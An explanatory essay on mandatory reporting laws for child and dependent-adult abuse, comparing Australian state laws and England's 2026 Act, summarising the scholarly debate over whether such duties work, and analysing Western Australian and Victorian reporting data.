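# Mandated reporters and third-party observers in place of complaints from people who cannot complain

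## Why some people cannot complain, and how a reporting duty fills the gap

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority about suspected harm to a child or a dependent adult. In most places it falls on teachers, doctors, nurses, police officers and others whose work brings them close to those at risk. They are usually called mandated reporters. Victims often cannot complain in time, or at all, so legislators have imposed the duty on third-party observers, who are neither the victim nor the suspect but can see signs that something is wrong.

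The problem extends beyond child abuse. Parents, nursing homes and financial guardians are all supposed to serve the interests of another person, the beneficiary. So are AI agents, programs that with little supervision pay bills or file claims for someone. Reporting duties for human carers go back about sixty years, so they are the obvious place to look before asking whether anyone could monitor these agents in the same way.

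### What a complaint does

Most systems for catching bad treatment rely on complaints. When a bank customer finds a charge she didn't make, she calls the bank and identifies the account, date and amount. This saves the bank from searching for the charge itself, and it gives the bank information no inspector has, because only she knows for certain that she didn't make the purchase. Without complaints, an authority must either inspect everybody, which is expensive and intrusive, or inspect at random, which finds little when harm is rare.

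To complain, a victim must recognise the treatment as wrong, have some means of telling, know somebody to tell, and expect that telling will not make life worse. The listener must then believe the complaint. An infant cannot recognise the treatment as wrong. Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh (2020) point out in *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* that a considerable proportion of physical abuse, including its most severe forms, occurs in the first three or four years of life, when children are least able to seek help. Very few physical abuse reports to American and Australian agencies come from the child.

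Older children can speak, but most do not tell anyone about sexual abuse. A review cited by Mathews and colleagues found that 60 to 70 per cent of adult survivors of child sexual abuse had told no one during childhood. In a study of 487 men whose abuse began at an average age of 10.3, the men first told someone after an average of 21 years, at an average age of 32. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, a national inquiry, found a similar gap of 22 years among survivors who came forward to it.

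Those averages leave out people who never tell, because a delay can't be measured until it ends. *Disclosing Child Sexual Abuse to a Health Professional*, a synthesis of earlier research, puts that group at 20 per cent of women and 39 per cent of men. *Lessons learned from child sexual abuse research* (Collin-Vézina, Daigneault and Hébert, 2013) cites a Canadian population study that found 16 and 30 per cent. If anything, these figures are too low, because someone who has told no one in forty years may well not tell a researcher either.

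Abused children may stay silent because they feel responsible for the abuse, want to protect the abuser, have heard threats about what will happen if they tell, or do not know that what is happening to them is abuse, according to the Western Australian Government's *Mandatory Reporting Guide* (2025). The position is worst when the abuser is also the carer, because telling may cut off the child's care and keeping quiet prolongs the abuse. *Aspects of social support and disclosure in the context of institutional abuse* describes this dilemma for children who depend on an abusive caregiver.

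Even a child who reports abuse may not be believed or helped. *Empowerment or Threat*, an article on perceptions of childhood abuse, cites a study in which listeners believed victims in only one third of cases, and in almost half of these nobody acted to stop the abuse. In an Australian survey, *Still unseen and ignored*, two thirds of respondents either thought that children make up stories of abuse or were unsure whether to believe them. Three quarters of the same respondents understood that abused children are unlikely to tell, so many evidently held both views. These answers concern children in general, and people may respond better to a particular child.

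A person with dementia faces the same obstacles in a different order. She may recognise the slap or the missing money at the time but forget it by evening. If she does tell someone, her illness gives the listener a ready reason to doubt her, and the person she accuses may be the one who cooks her meals. Figures for childhood abuse come from people who grew up, got away and answered questions decades later. Nobody can assemble similar figures for advanced dementia, because people with dementia become less able to report abuse as time passes.

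### The battered child and the first laws

The first reporting laws dealt with victims who could hardly speak. In 1962 the American paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues published "The Battered-Child Syndrome", an article on the physical abuse of young children. That same year Congress amended the Social Security Act to require every state to include child protection in its child welfare system. Laws on abuse and neglect followed in all 50 states, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *New Directions in Child Abuse and Neglect Research* (2014). Mathews and colleagues trace the first reporting duties of the 1960s to the extreme vulnerability of infants and the fact that physical abuse happens in private, with hardly any witnesses. They add that legislators also wanted to overcome people's tendency to do nothing when they know of or suspect serious abuse.

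In 1974 the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act tied federal money to conditions on state law, and state legislatures continued to widen the list of people who must report. Scores of other countries have since adopted reporting duties. The Australian state of Victoria has had one for physical and sexual abuse since November 1993, the key provisions of Ireland's law took effect in December 2017, and England did not legislate until 2026. Over time, reporting duties were extended from physical abuse to sexual abuse. This was a significant change because the duties were first created to deal with injured infants, whereas sexual abuse mostly leaves no physical evidence.

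Some reporting laws also cover dependent adults. The support service 1800RESPECT notes in *Mandatory reporting* that some Australian states have such laws for abuse and neglect in psychiatric, aged-care and other residential services.

### One case, from harm to protection

Several people must act before someone who has been harmed is protected, and the case can stop with any of them. The steps form the reporting chain: harm, visible sign, suspicion, report, screening, investigation, finding, protection. In an invented but ordinary case, a teacher in Victoria notices bruises on a seven-year-old boy's upper arm as the boy reaches for a book.

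The harm happened somewhere else, so the teacher can learn of it only through a sign. In this case she saw one because a sleeve rode up, but often there is none. Some physical abuse leaves no clear mark, clothing hides other injuries, and many of the rest look just like injuries from an accidental fall.

The teacher becomes suspicious when she asks the boy how he hurt his arm and his answer does not fit the bruises. She also remembers that he was away for three days last week. Under Victorian law, she must report if she now believes, on reasonable grounds and in the course of her work, that he has suffered or is likely to suffer significant harm from physical injury, and that his parents have not protected him or are unlikely to. She does not have to know who did it. No Australian state or territory requires a reporter to be certain, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies'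 guide *Mandatory reporting of child abuse and neglect* (2026).

A mandated reporter who believes a child needs protection must report to the head of the state's child protection department as soon as practicable, and must report again whenever she learns of further grounds for that belief. If she only wonders whether the child needs protection, she doesn't have to report, but the law protects her if she does.

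The agency then screens the report, deciding whether to look into it. The law that requires the teacher to report and the law that allows the agency to intervene set different thresholds, so her report can be proper and still lead to no immediate action. The Australian Institute of Family Studies explains that agencies read reports together with whatever else is on file, and a report that falls short of the threshold alone may help meet it when a doctor reports the same boy in the spring.

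If the agency takes up the case, its workers investigate. They might see the boy, talk to his parents and ask a doctor about the bruises. They then reach a finding, and the report is "substantiated" if the agency has confirmed the allegation to its legal standard. Protection comes last and may mean supporting the family, supervising it more closely or, in the worst cases, removing the child. Many reports end with information or services for the family and no formal intervention.

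Sexual abuse cases are dropped in much the same way. Collin-Vézina and colleagues note that agencies may be less likely to investigate a case when the suspect is not the child's caregiver, because such cases can fall outside child welfare's mandate. Investigators may later find the child's testimony unreliable or the evidence questionable.

A legal duty directly affects only one step in this chain, from suspicion to report. It cannot make a bruise visible or give the agency more investigators. The training that usually comes with the duty may help with the previous step by teaching people which signs to take seriously.

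### What a reporting law contains

Reporting laws cover much the same matters but differ widely in how they settle them. Western Australia's *Children and Community Services Act 2004* places a narrow duty on named occupations, while the neighbouring Northern Territory has a universal duty that binds everyone. The table compares the two, with the Northern Territory entries taken from the Australian Institute of Family Studies.

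| | Western Australia | Northern Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Members of 14 named occupations | Any person |
| What harm | Sexual abuse that has happened or is continuing | Any significant harm to a child, or exploitation, that has happened or is likely |
| What degree of suspicion | Belief on reasonable grounds | Belief on reasonable grounds |
| To whom | The Department of Communities | The head of the department or a police officer |
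| How fast | As soon as practicable | As soon as possible |
| Protection for the reporter | Immunity and confidentiality | Immunity and confidentiality |
| Maximum penalty for silence | A fine of $6,000 | 200 penalty units (a unit is a sum that the government sets and revises) |

On 1 January 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report child sexual abuse. The clear starting date has since made the state useful to researchers. Boarding supervisors followed in 2016. Eight more groups joined between November 2022 and May 2025, including psychologists, early childhood workers and ministers of religion. Ministers must report even what they hear in confession. The Western Australian Government's current official page, *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA*, describes the expansion as complete.

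The duty covers only beliefs that people form in the course of their work, paid or unpaid. A nurse in Perth who comes to believe outside work that somebody is abusing a neighbour's child may report it, but she commits no offence if she does not. She would commit an offence by not reporting it in Darwin, in the Northern Territory.

The types of harm a law covers matter just as much. The Victorian teacher with the bruised pupil would have no duty under this Act if she taught in Perth, because it does not cover physical abuse, emotional abuse or neglect. The Western Australian Government's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, says professionals "can and should" notify the department of such concerns but are not required to. (Family Court staff have a separate and broader duty under another Act.) The main duty also excludes sexual abuse that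 a reporter only expects to happen, whereas Victoria and the Northern Territory both include likely harm.

The test for "belief on reasonable grounds" is whether a reasonable colleague in the same job, knowing what the reporter knew, would have formed the same belief. The Western Australian Government says the grounds may include the reporter's own observation of the child or of an adult with the child, the child's own words, and information from a relative, neighbour or sibling in a position to know. The reporter does not have to prove anything. Because the test refers to people in the same job, a paediatrician and a boarding supervisor could see the same child and have different duties.

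Some other laws use "suspicion", which is nominally a lower threshold than belief. The Australian Institute of Family Studies thinks the distinction probably makes no difference to what people report, and should make none. That may be right, but both words leave a lot of room for interpretation. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council cite 2005 research that found wide variation in how American mandated reporters interpret "reasonable suspicion".

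Reports in Western Australia go to the Mandatory Reporting Service, which takes them at any hour. A reporter may telephone first but must then send a written report, ideally within 24 hours, and risks a $3,000 fine for not sending one. The report must include the reporter's name, the child's name or a description, and the grounds for the belief. The service sends a copy to the police, makes an initial assessment, and may then refer the matter to a district office for investigation.

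So the reporter is not anonymous to the agency, and the Act makes up for this in two ways. First, anyone who reports in good faith incurs no civil or criminal liability and breaches no duty of confidentiality or professional ethics, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Second, the Act restricts who may learn the reporter's identity. An official who reveals it outside the permitted exceptions, such as a police investigation, faces up to a $24,000 fine and two years in prison. Failing to report carries a quarter of that fine and no prison term, which suggests that the legislature took the fear of exposure seriously.

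A teacher charged with failing to report has a defence if she can prove that she honestly and reasonably believed someone else had already reported the same grounds, or that the department was already acting. Prosecutors normally have 36 months to bring a case. Some legislatures set no penalty. The child protection Act in New South Wales, for example, specifies none, although the state's reporting duty is one of the broadest in Australia.

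The difference between laws that name occupations and laws that impose a universal duty is smaller than the table suggests. Anyone in Western Australia may report voluntarily with similar protection, and Mathews and colleagues observe that members of the public make a large share of reports even where only professionals must report. Most Australian states and territories also have criminal laws that require all adults to tell the police about child sexual offences they know of. The narrower laws impose a duty to act on mere belief or suspicion, but only on people who have regular contact with children and some training in what to look for. A universal duty also covers people without that training, which adds many more potential observers.

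### Detection rate, precision and substantiation

Two fractions describe how well any of this works. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of all real cases that reach the agency. Precision is the share of reports that concern real cases. Write N for the number of real cases, R for the number of reports and T for the number of reports that concern real cases, and assume for simplicity that no case produces more than one report. Then:

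- detection rate = T / N
- precision = T / R

Suppose a district has 1,000 abused children and its agency receives 500 reports, 300 of which each concern a different one of those children. The detection rate is 300/1,000, or 30 per cent, and precision is 300/500, or 60 per cent. The other 200 reports are unfounded, meaning that the reported harm did not happen, whether the reporter was mistaken or acted in bad faith.

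A high detection rate can go with low precision, and the reverse. If teachers reported every pupil, the detection rate would be 100 per cent, but precision, the share of reported pupils who are in fact abused, would fall to the proportion of abused children in the school. A teacher who reported only on conclusive evidence would have excellent precision but would find almost none of the abused pupils.

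The agency can count R but cannot observe T, so it uses substantiated reports as a stand-in. If investigators in the same district substantiate 150 of the 500 reports, the substantiation rate is 30 per cent, half the true precision, because the evidence fell short in 150 real cases. An agency can also make the opposite error and confirm a false allegation. The errors are not evenly distributed either. Collin-Vézina and colleagues cite an American study in which workers were less likely to substantiate cases with male victims. They also describe how a case with weak proof may be recorded as "unfounded". That label covers both abuse that investigators could not confirm and alleged abuse that never took place, so readers of official statistics on false reports have to find out which of the two the agency was counting.

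N is even harder to determine because it also includes the cases that never reached the agency, and the agency has no files on those. An agency that knows of 300 real cases might serve a district with 600 or one with 3,000. Its detection rate would be 50 per cent in the first district and 10 per cent in the second, but its records could look the same.

Researchers estimate the number of unreported cases mainly by asking people later about their childhoods. Collin-Vézina and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 217 studies in which about 127 people per 1,000 described sexual abuse in childhood, compared with 4 per 1,000 in studies based on official reports. The two rates measure different things. The official rate estimates incidence, which counts new cases over some period, often a year, while the survey rate covers a whole childhood. Official counts also tend to leave out cases that reached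 the agency but were screened out or not substantiated. These differences are too small to explain the whole gap, and most cases surely do go undetected, but a thirtyfold gap does not mean that agencies hear of only one case in thirty.

Survey answers arrive decades late, so they describe how well an earlier generation of teachers and doctors did. Surveys also miss people who still will not tell and people who were too young to remember. People with advanced dementia cannot be surveyed later, so an estimate of N has to rest on what relatives, staff and doctors noticed. If they all missed the same harm, the estimate will leave it out, and the detection rate will look better than it is.

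## Three positions on compulsory reporting

People who share the aims of a reporting duty have argued for decades about whether it works, because nobody can count the cases that never reach an agency. In 1998 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that legislators had adopted the duty without evidence that it worked, and that no reliable study had yet shown good or bad effects on children. Youth Today's opinion piece *Mandatory child abuse reporting belongs in dustbin, new research makes clear* (2020) quotes that conclusion against the laws, but it was equally a reason in 1998 not to be sure that they did harm.

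Some scholars want to keep the duty broad, others would replace it with voluntary help, and England has just legislated for a narrow version.

### Keep the duty broad

The Australian legal scholar Ben Mathews argued in detail for a legal duty to report in *Does the protection of vulnerable children require a system of mandatory reporting* (2012). He addressed the argument to New Zealand, which had no such law and whose government was then reviewing its child protection policy.

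His argument, like the first reporting laws, starts from the fact that parents and other carers inflict most severe abuse in private. A father who has fractured his baby's skull will not report it, and the baby cannot, so the case stays hidden unless somebody outside the family reports it.

People outside the family, however, have many reasons to say nothing. The father may seem decent, the fracture might have an innocent cause, and a mistaken accusation would be dreadful for everyone. Kempe and his colleagues complained in 1962 that doctors looked away from such injuries, and Mathews cites later studies in which professionals did not report suspected abuse because they were not certain. If the duty to report starts at reasonable suspicion, a doctor does not need to be certain. She also no longer has to decide whether to report. *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Marginalised Families*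 (Douglas and Walsh, 2015) lists this among the advantages that supporters claim. And she can tell the family that the law required her to report.

Mathews argues that the duty must also be set in law, because a professional code cannot protect the reporter. British doctors had a duty to report under their professional guidance but no statutory immunity. According to Mathews, parents harassed some doctors who had reported in good faith, others faced disciplinary proceedings, and doctors became less willing to report or to take child protection posts. Other pressures may have contributed to that reluctance. Even so, only a legislature can protect doctors from being sued over honest mistakes.

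Critics say that compulsory reporting laws overwhelm agencies with needless reports. Mathews accepts that a new duty to report leads to more reports that investigators cannot substantiate, but denies that all of these are wasted. Members of the public make many of them. Several people may report the same child, and in New South Wales police notifications about domestic violence increased the total. A legislator therefore cannot judge from the total whether teachers report sexual abuse carelessly. Mathews adds that in the United States almost twice as many children receive services after an unsubstantiated report as after a substantiated one.

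Mathews wants legislators to choose which harms, occupations and degrees of seriousness a reporting law should cover, to train reporters, and to match the duty to what the agency can handle. He does not defend every broad law, and he regards reporting as only one part of child protection, alongside efforts to prevent abuse.

### Replace the duty with voluntary help

In 2005 the American psychologist Gary Melton attacked compulsory reporting in "Mandated Reporting: A Policy without Reason". He argued that the sponsors of the first laws wrongly imagined a fairly small number of badly injured children whom doctors would recognise if they looked, so the obvious task was to find them. Maltreatment turned out to be far more common and more varied, and much of it is neglect. By then agencies already knew of more families than they could help, and further reports led to more investigations but not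 more help.

Some early supporters had come to a similar view much earlier. Youth Today quotes Eli Newberger, a Boston pediatrician, who wrote in 1983 that professionals like him would never have urged legislators to define abuse so broadly if they had known what they later learned.

The critics also argue that a duty to report changes the job of the person who has it. A nurse who visits a new mother is useful because the mother tells her that she hasn't slept, that her boyfriend drinks, or that yesterday she had to leave the room because she was afraid of what she might do. If the nurse may have to report this to an agency that can take the baby away, the mother has good reason to say that everything is fine. The sociologist Kelley Fong, who has interviewed low-income mothers, describes women who keep seeing doctors and teachers but hide their difficulties from them. The libertarian Reason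 Foundation likewise argues in a policy study that families see a threat of removal in every offer of services, whether or not the threat is real.

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar who calls the American system "family policing", adds that this surveillance falls most heavily on poor and Black families. She argues that a duty that covers schools and clinics turns the places where these families seek help into places where the state watches them. Mical Raz, a doctor and historian, traces part of the problem to the 1970s, when campaigners presented abuse as equally common in all classes. This won political support but drew attention away from poverty, even as legislators widened the definitions of what people had to report.

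Melton concluded that countries with reporting laws should rebuild them around voluntary assistance and what he called "norms of caring that prevent harm to children". In South Carolina he led Strong Communities for Children, which recruited volunteers and local organisations to look out for families with young children. If the duty to report were repealed, anyone could still report, and a doctor who saw a fractured skull presumably would. Repeal would change what happens in doubtful cases, where a nurse could offer help first and keep the mother's confidence.

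Some reformers want professionals to become "mandated supporters". A teacher whose pupil comes to school hungry would put the family in touch with a food bank or a benefits adviser, and would call the child protection agency only if she thought the child was in danger. The more radical versions replace the legal duty to report with this kind of support. The milder ones, including a training initiative in Los Angeles County, keep the duty and teach professionals how to help families whose main trouble is poverty.

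Several American states have moved partly in this direction. New York rewrote its compulsory training to warn reporters against bias and mistaking poverty for neglect, and it opened a telephone line, HEARS, that directs parents to food, housing and childcare. Under California's reporting law, a parent's economic disadvantage has not in itself counted as neglect since 2023. Texas stopped taking anonymous reports on its child abuse hotline in September 2023, and New York's legislature voted for a similar change in 2025. Ending anonymity is aimed mainly at malicious reports by neighbours and former partners, and it has little effect on mandated reporters, who generally give their names anyway.

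### The replies to Melton

Brett Drake and Melissa Jonson-Reid, professors of social work, answered Melton in 2007 with federal data. Washington University in St. Louis' *Scathing critiques of mandated reporting laws, Child Protective Services have little basis* (2007) summarises their argument. They estimated that agencies spent 5 to 10 per cent of their resources, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, on taking in and investigating reports, so investigation could hardly be displacing help. Federal reports showed that families often received services after an investigation. In various studies, two thirds to three quarters of families were satisfied with how the agency had treated them. Therapists acknowledged that reports sometimes disrupted treatment, but thought they did the relationship with the client more good than harm.

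Drake and Jonson-Reid also checked whether the duty to report had caused reports to quadruple since the mid-1970s. If the duty on professionals were the cause, their reports should have grown faster than everybody else's, but both grew at about the same rate. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Melton's complaint, although the laws could also have increased reports from other people, since publicity about them reached neighbours as well as teachers and some states require every adult to report.

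The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence because they come from families who had already dealt with an agency. They leave out mothers who told their nurses nothing in order to avoid one. The budget figures aren't a full answer to the complaint either. Much of the money that agencies did not spend on investigation went to foster care, which is not the help most parents would have asked for.

A year later, in *Mandated Reporting is Still a Policy with Reason*, Mathews and Bross (2008) accepted that reporting systems were imperfect but argued that voluntary help cannot find the worst cases, because families must be willing to seek it. They thought the most serious problems lay in what agencies do with reports, and that giving up many substantiated cases would be the wrong way to fix them. Their argument is hard to answer in the case of the fractured skull. But it assumes that legislators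 will pay for better responses, and enacting a duty to report costs far less than providing the services that are supposed to follow.

The British campaign group Mandate Now objects to Melton on different grounds. In *Can reliance be placed on a report used by academics and others*, it agrees with much of his article but considers it inapplicable to child sexual abuse. The group campaigns for a reporting law, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the distinction is fair. One can accept most of Melton's case about neglect and still want a duty to report sexual abuse. A food bank may be the right response when a child is hungry, but it will not stop a swimming coach who abuses the children he trains, and their parents may be willing to cooperate with the authorities.

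### Narrow the duty: England's 2026 Act

England has adopted a duty of this narrower kind. The duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers only child sex offences and applies only when there is fairly direct evidence. It applies to anyone aged 18 or over who engages in "regulated activity" with children in England, a category from earlier safeguarding law that includes teachers, healthcare workers and sports coaches, including volunteers. A schedule adds some other roles. The Act also ends an exemption for people who work under supervision, so the duty should cover a regular classroom volunteer, but not a parent who occasionally helps.

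Such a person must report if, in the course of that activity, one of five things happens:

- she witnesses a child sex offence;
- a child tells her something that would lead a reasonable person in the same activity to suspect one;
- somebody tells her something that would lead such a person to suspect that the speaker has committed one;
- she sees an image or hears a recording that seems to capture one;
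- she sees an image that it may be an offence to possess.

The Act adds "and no others", which limits when a teacher must report. If a mother tells a teacher that she thinks her boyfriend is abusing her son, the teacher has no duty under the Act to report it, because the mother is not a child and is not confessing. If the boy's nine-year-old sister says the same thing, the teacher must report it. In Western Australia, a teacher may have to report a belief based partly on information from a relative.

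The report goes to the police or the local authority as soon as practicable, and may be oral or written. The teacher can wait up to seven days while she reasonably believes reporting would endanger the child, or that somebody else will report in that time. She can therefore hand the matter to the school's safeguarding lead, but if the lead has not reported it after a week, she must do so herself. The Act makes an exception for consensual activity between children aged 13 or over, if the adult is satisfied that a report would be inappropriate. Ministers may also exempt confidential services for children.

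The law grew out of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), which heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult, who then told no one outside the institution. IICSA's *Mandatory reporting for England and for Wales* (2022) recommended a duty that would remove "subjective filters of self-interest, fear, seriousness or credibility". The government adopted part of that recommendation.

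| | IICSA's recommendation | *Crime and Policing Act 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Where | England and Wales | England |
| A child or an abuser discloses abuse | Duty to report | Duty to report |
| An adult in a listed role witnesses abuse | Duty to report | Duty to report |
| She sees recognised signs, such as a pregnancy | Duty to report | No duty |
| She stays silent after a disclosure or after witnessing abuse | Criminal offence | No offence, but a possible bar from work with children |
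| Somebody obstructs a report | No separate offence proposed | Offence, with up to seven years in prison |
| Confidential relationships | No exceptions | Ministers may exempt confidential services for children |

The Home Office explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) why failing to report carries no criminal penalty. Millions of people take part in regulated activity, many of them unpaid, and the government feared a "chilling effect" if an honest mistake could put a volunteer in court. Someone who fails to report may instead be referred to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can bar people from working with children, and to a professional regulator. This could end a teacher's or nurse's career, while a parent who coaches on Saturdays would lose much less.

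In the House of Lords, Baroness Walmsley argued for a criminal penalty for failing to report, partly because it would bring England into line with France and Australia (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Baroness Walmsley contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*). The comparison holds for France, where the law provides for prison, but not for all of Australia. IICSA notes that New South Wales dropped its penalty in 2010 and that Ireland has none. The Lords rejected a penalty by 177 votes to 71 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

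The obstruction offence is aimed at people who cover up abuse, such as a headteacher who pressures a junior colleague not to report it. It applies to anyone who knows that a person has a duty to report and acts intending to prevent or deter her from doing so. An accused person has a defence if she only made representations about the timing of the report in the child's best interests. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Grey-Thompson objected that people can conceal abuse in many ways that the offence does not cover. One gap arises because the five triggers do not include a school nurse learning that a twelve-year-old is pregnant when the girl has said nothing about how it happened. The nurse has no duty under the Act, so a headteacher who tells her to keep quiet does not commit this offence.

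Whether the duty covers confession is still in dispute. Birrell (2026), in *New law says clergy ‘not legally bound to report’ disclosures of abuse*, reported in August that priests would not have to pass on what they hear in confession, because hearing confessions is not a regulated activity. The Home Office replied that people who work or volunteer with children have no religious exemption. Both statements can be true, because a priest who runs a youth club must report what a child tells him at the club but may not have to report the same words heard in confession. The National Secular Society called this "an indefensible loophole", and IICSA had opposed any exception for confession. The Church of England's bishops plan to debate the matter in October 2026.

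The duty is not yet in force. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and a Home Office minister said in a published answer in June that the duty would start no earlier than twelve months after Royal Assent (Parallel Parliament, *Offences against Children*, 2026).

### What the narrow duty leaves out

The main objection to the English Act is that it doesn't require anyone to report a suspicion. Most abused children tell nobody during childhood, and infants can't, so a duty that depends on a child speaking will often not arise. Few adults witness sexual abuse, and few abusers admit to it. The evidence a teacher or nurse is most likely to come across is a sign of abuse, and IICSA found that adults had missed or ignored clear signs, including sexualised behaviour, sexually transmitted diseases and pregnancy.

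Mandate Now's *Amendments to the Policing and Crime Bill 2025* therefore proposed requiring reports from anyone who knows of abuse, suspects it or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. Family Law's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward under Crime* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also questioned whether the bill's narrower duty would protect children effectively. Baroness Walmsley moved an amendment that would have made physical signs, a child's behaviour and an adult's behaviour around a child triggers for the duty. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that the Lords defeated it by 178 votes to 61.

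The Home Office factsheet does not directly answer this objection. The government can point to existing guidance, which the Act leaves in place, under which professionals should report suspected abuse. A teacher who notices worrying signs should still refer the child, but she does not break the new law if she fails to. But IICSA had described the existing provisions on reporting as "confusing, unfocussed and ineffective".

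The inquiry wanted a duty to report signs without any criminal penalty, so the fear of criminalising volunteers doesn't explain the omission either. A better defence is that signs are ambiguous and the threat of being barred is also frightening. A coach who could lose his place at the club for misreading a child's behaviour might report everything or stop coaching.

The government itself expects the duty to change little. Its forecast, given in *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, is about 310 more reported offences a year, or 0.3 per cent on top of the roughly 102,000 that the police already record. A national crime survey suggests that 3.1 million adults experienced sexual abuse before they turned 16, so a rise of that size would reveal very little of the abuse that is now hidden. The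 forecast rests on an assumption about how far publicity will prompt people to report disclosures they might otherwise have kept quiet, so the true number could be quite different.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how many innocent families an agency may investigate to protect one child. With dependent adults it is also about autonomy, since a competent adult may not want anyone to report. Much of it, though, turns on quantities that researchers could in principle measure. Suppose that a duty adds ΔT reports about real cases and ΔU unfounded ones. Let p be the chance that a report about a real case leads to protection, b the harm that protection then prevents, c the cost of an unfounded report, and A the harm done when frightened families avoid help. The duty does more good than harm if

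p × b × ΔT > c × ΔU + A

Mathews and Bross expect ΔT to be large. Melton expects p to be small, because agencies cannot help the families they already know. He and the critics of family surveillance also expect A to be large. England's legislators have tried to keep ΔU low by requiring direct evidence, and have probably accepted a low ΔT in return.

The easiest of these questions to study is whether reporting duties lead to the discovery of more real cases, at least where a law starts on a known date, as Western Australia's did in 2009. England will be a poor test if the government's forecast of a 0.3 per cent change is right, because recorded offences were already rising and such a small change would be lost in normal yearly variation.

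The harm from unfounded reports is harder to establish, because families bear much of it and agencies do not record it. The harm done when people avoid seeking help is even harder to establish, because agencies have no record of a mother who never asks for it.

The duty's protective effect is the least certain of all. In England, the duty would cost an estimated £77 million over ten years, mostly for the police. The RPC estimates that it would have to prevent around 80 offences a year to cover this, or roughly one for every four of the 310 extra reported offences. The calculation leaves out the cost of taking more children into care, and the government has not estimated how many offences the duty will prevent.

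## Do reporting laws find more real cases?

Supporters of a duty to report expect it to produce many more reports of real cases. Researchers have to judge this by the number of substantiated reports, which can change when an agency alters its standards or hires more staff, even if teachers and doctors report as before.

### Western Australia before and after 2009

Western Australia is the best place to look for an effect because its reporting duty began on a single day, 1 January 2009, and covered only sexual abuse. In *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) compared reports from the first five occupations required to report, in the three years before the duty began and the four years after.

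| Yearly average | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by the five occupations | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Reports investigated | 451 | 1,363 | 912 |
| Cases substantiated | 160 | 327 | 167 |
| Substantiated cases as a share of reports | 24% | 13% | 9% of the added reports |

After the law, reports nearly quadrupled and substantiated cases doubled. Mathews, Lee and Norman conclude that the agency was identifying twice as many sexually abused children. The share of reports that investigators substantiated fell from 24 per cent to 13 per cent. The agency received 1,786 additional reports and substantiated 167 additional cases, a rate of about 9 per cent.

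The agency investigated only about half of the added reports and could not confirm a case it never looked into, so the nine in ten that went unconfirmed were not necessarily all false. Before the law, investigators looked into 68 per cent of reports and substantiated 35 per cent of those; afterwards they looked into 56 per cent and substantiated 24 per cent of those. If they had still substantiated 35 per cent of the cases they investigated, the share of all reports substantiated would have fallen only to about 20 per cent, so most of the drop came from investigations that ended without confirmation. Professionals were probably reporting weaker cases, as one would expect under a law that requires them to report what they believe without proof.

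The agency also seems to have underestimated the demand. The proportion of reports it investigated fell significantly in the first two years and then recovered to its old level. In 2009 it may not have investigated some reports that it would have investigated in 2008.

A before-and-after study with no comparison group can show that the rise coincided with the law, but not how much of it the law caused. The duty came with training for professionals and followed two government inquiries and a long period of media attention to sexual abuse. The figures also cover only the five occupations. If a teacher now reports the abuse of a girl whose aunt would otherwise have reported it, the number of substantiated cases from professionals rises even though the agency has found no additional case.

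### Victoria as a comparison

*Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse*, by Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh, counts each reported child once, whether the report came from a teacher, an aunt or both. It compares Western Australia with Victoria, where a reporting duty had covered both sexual and physical abuse since 1993 and did not change during the study. The table shows how many of every 100,000 children were reported.

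| Year | Sexual abuse, Western Australia | Sexual abuse, Victoria | Physical abuse, Western Australia | Physical abuse, Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 303 | 367 | 328 | 845 |
| 2007 | 322 | 262 | 353 | 834 |
| 2008 | 312 | 333 | 379 | 1,034 |
| 2009 | 550 | 334 | 485 | 1,165 |
| 2010 | 530 | 478 | 299 | 1,192 |
| 2011 | 621 | 493 | 382 | 1,104 |
| 2012 | 641 | 580 | 409 | 1,164 |

Victoria's figures for 2007 and Western Australia's for 2010 are too low because each state's agency was changing its recording system. Western Australia's 2010 figures also cover only ten months.

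Data from the duty's first year are strong evidence that it increased reporting. Between 2008 and 2009, the rate of sexual abuse reports rose from 312 to 550 in Western Australia but only from 333 to 334 in Victoria. National news coverage is unlikely to explain the increase, because it would probably have raised reporting in Victoria too.

By 2012 the comparison is much less favourable to the law. Victoria's rate had risen to 580 with no change in its law, while Western Australia's had reached 641. From 2008 to 2012, the rate rose by 329 in Western Australia and by 247 in Victoria, a difference of 82. That comparison would attribute a quarter of Western Australia's rise to the law, whereas one ending in 2009 would attribute nearly all of the rise to it.

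The earlier end point is probably fairer. Victoria held two inquiries in these years, one into vulnerable children and one into abuse in religious and other organisations. Both drew wide media coverage, which makes Victoria a poor guide to what would otherwise have happened in Western Australia. The inquiries can't explain all of Victoria's rise, since its rate had already risen sharply in 2010, before the government announced the first of them. Western Australia's rise also looks like a single step. Allowing for the two missing months, its rate for 2010 would have been about 640, and it stayed near that level for the next two years while Victoria's kept climbing.

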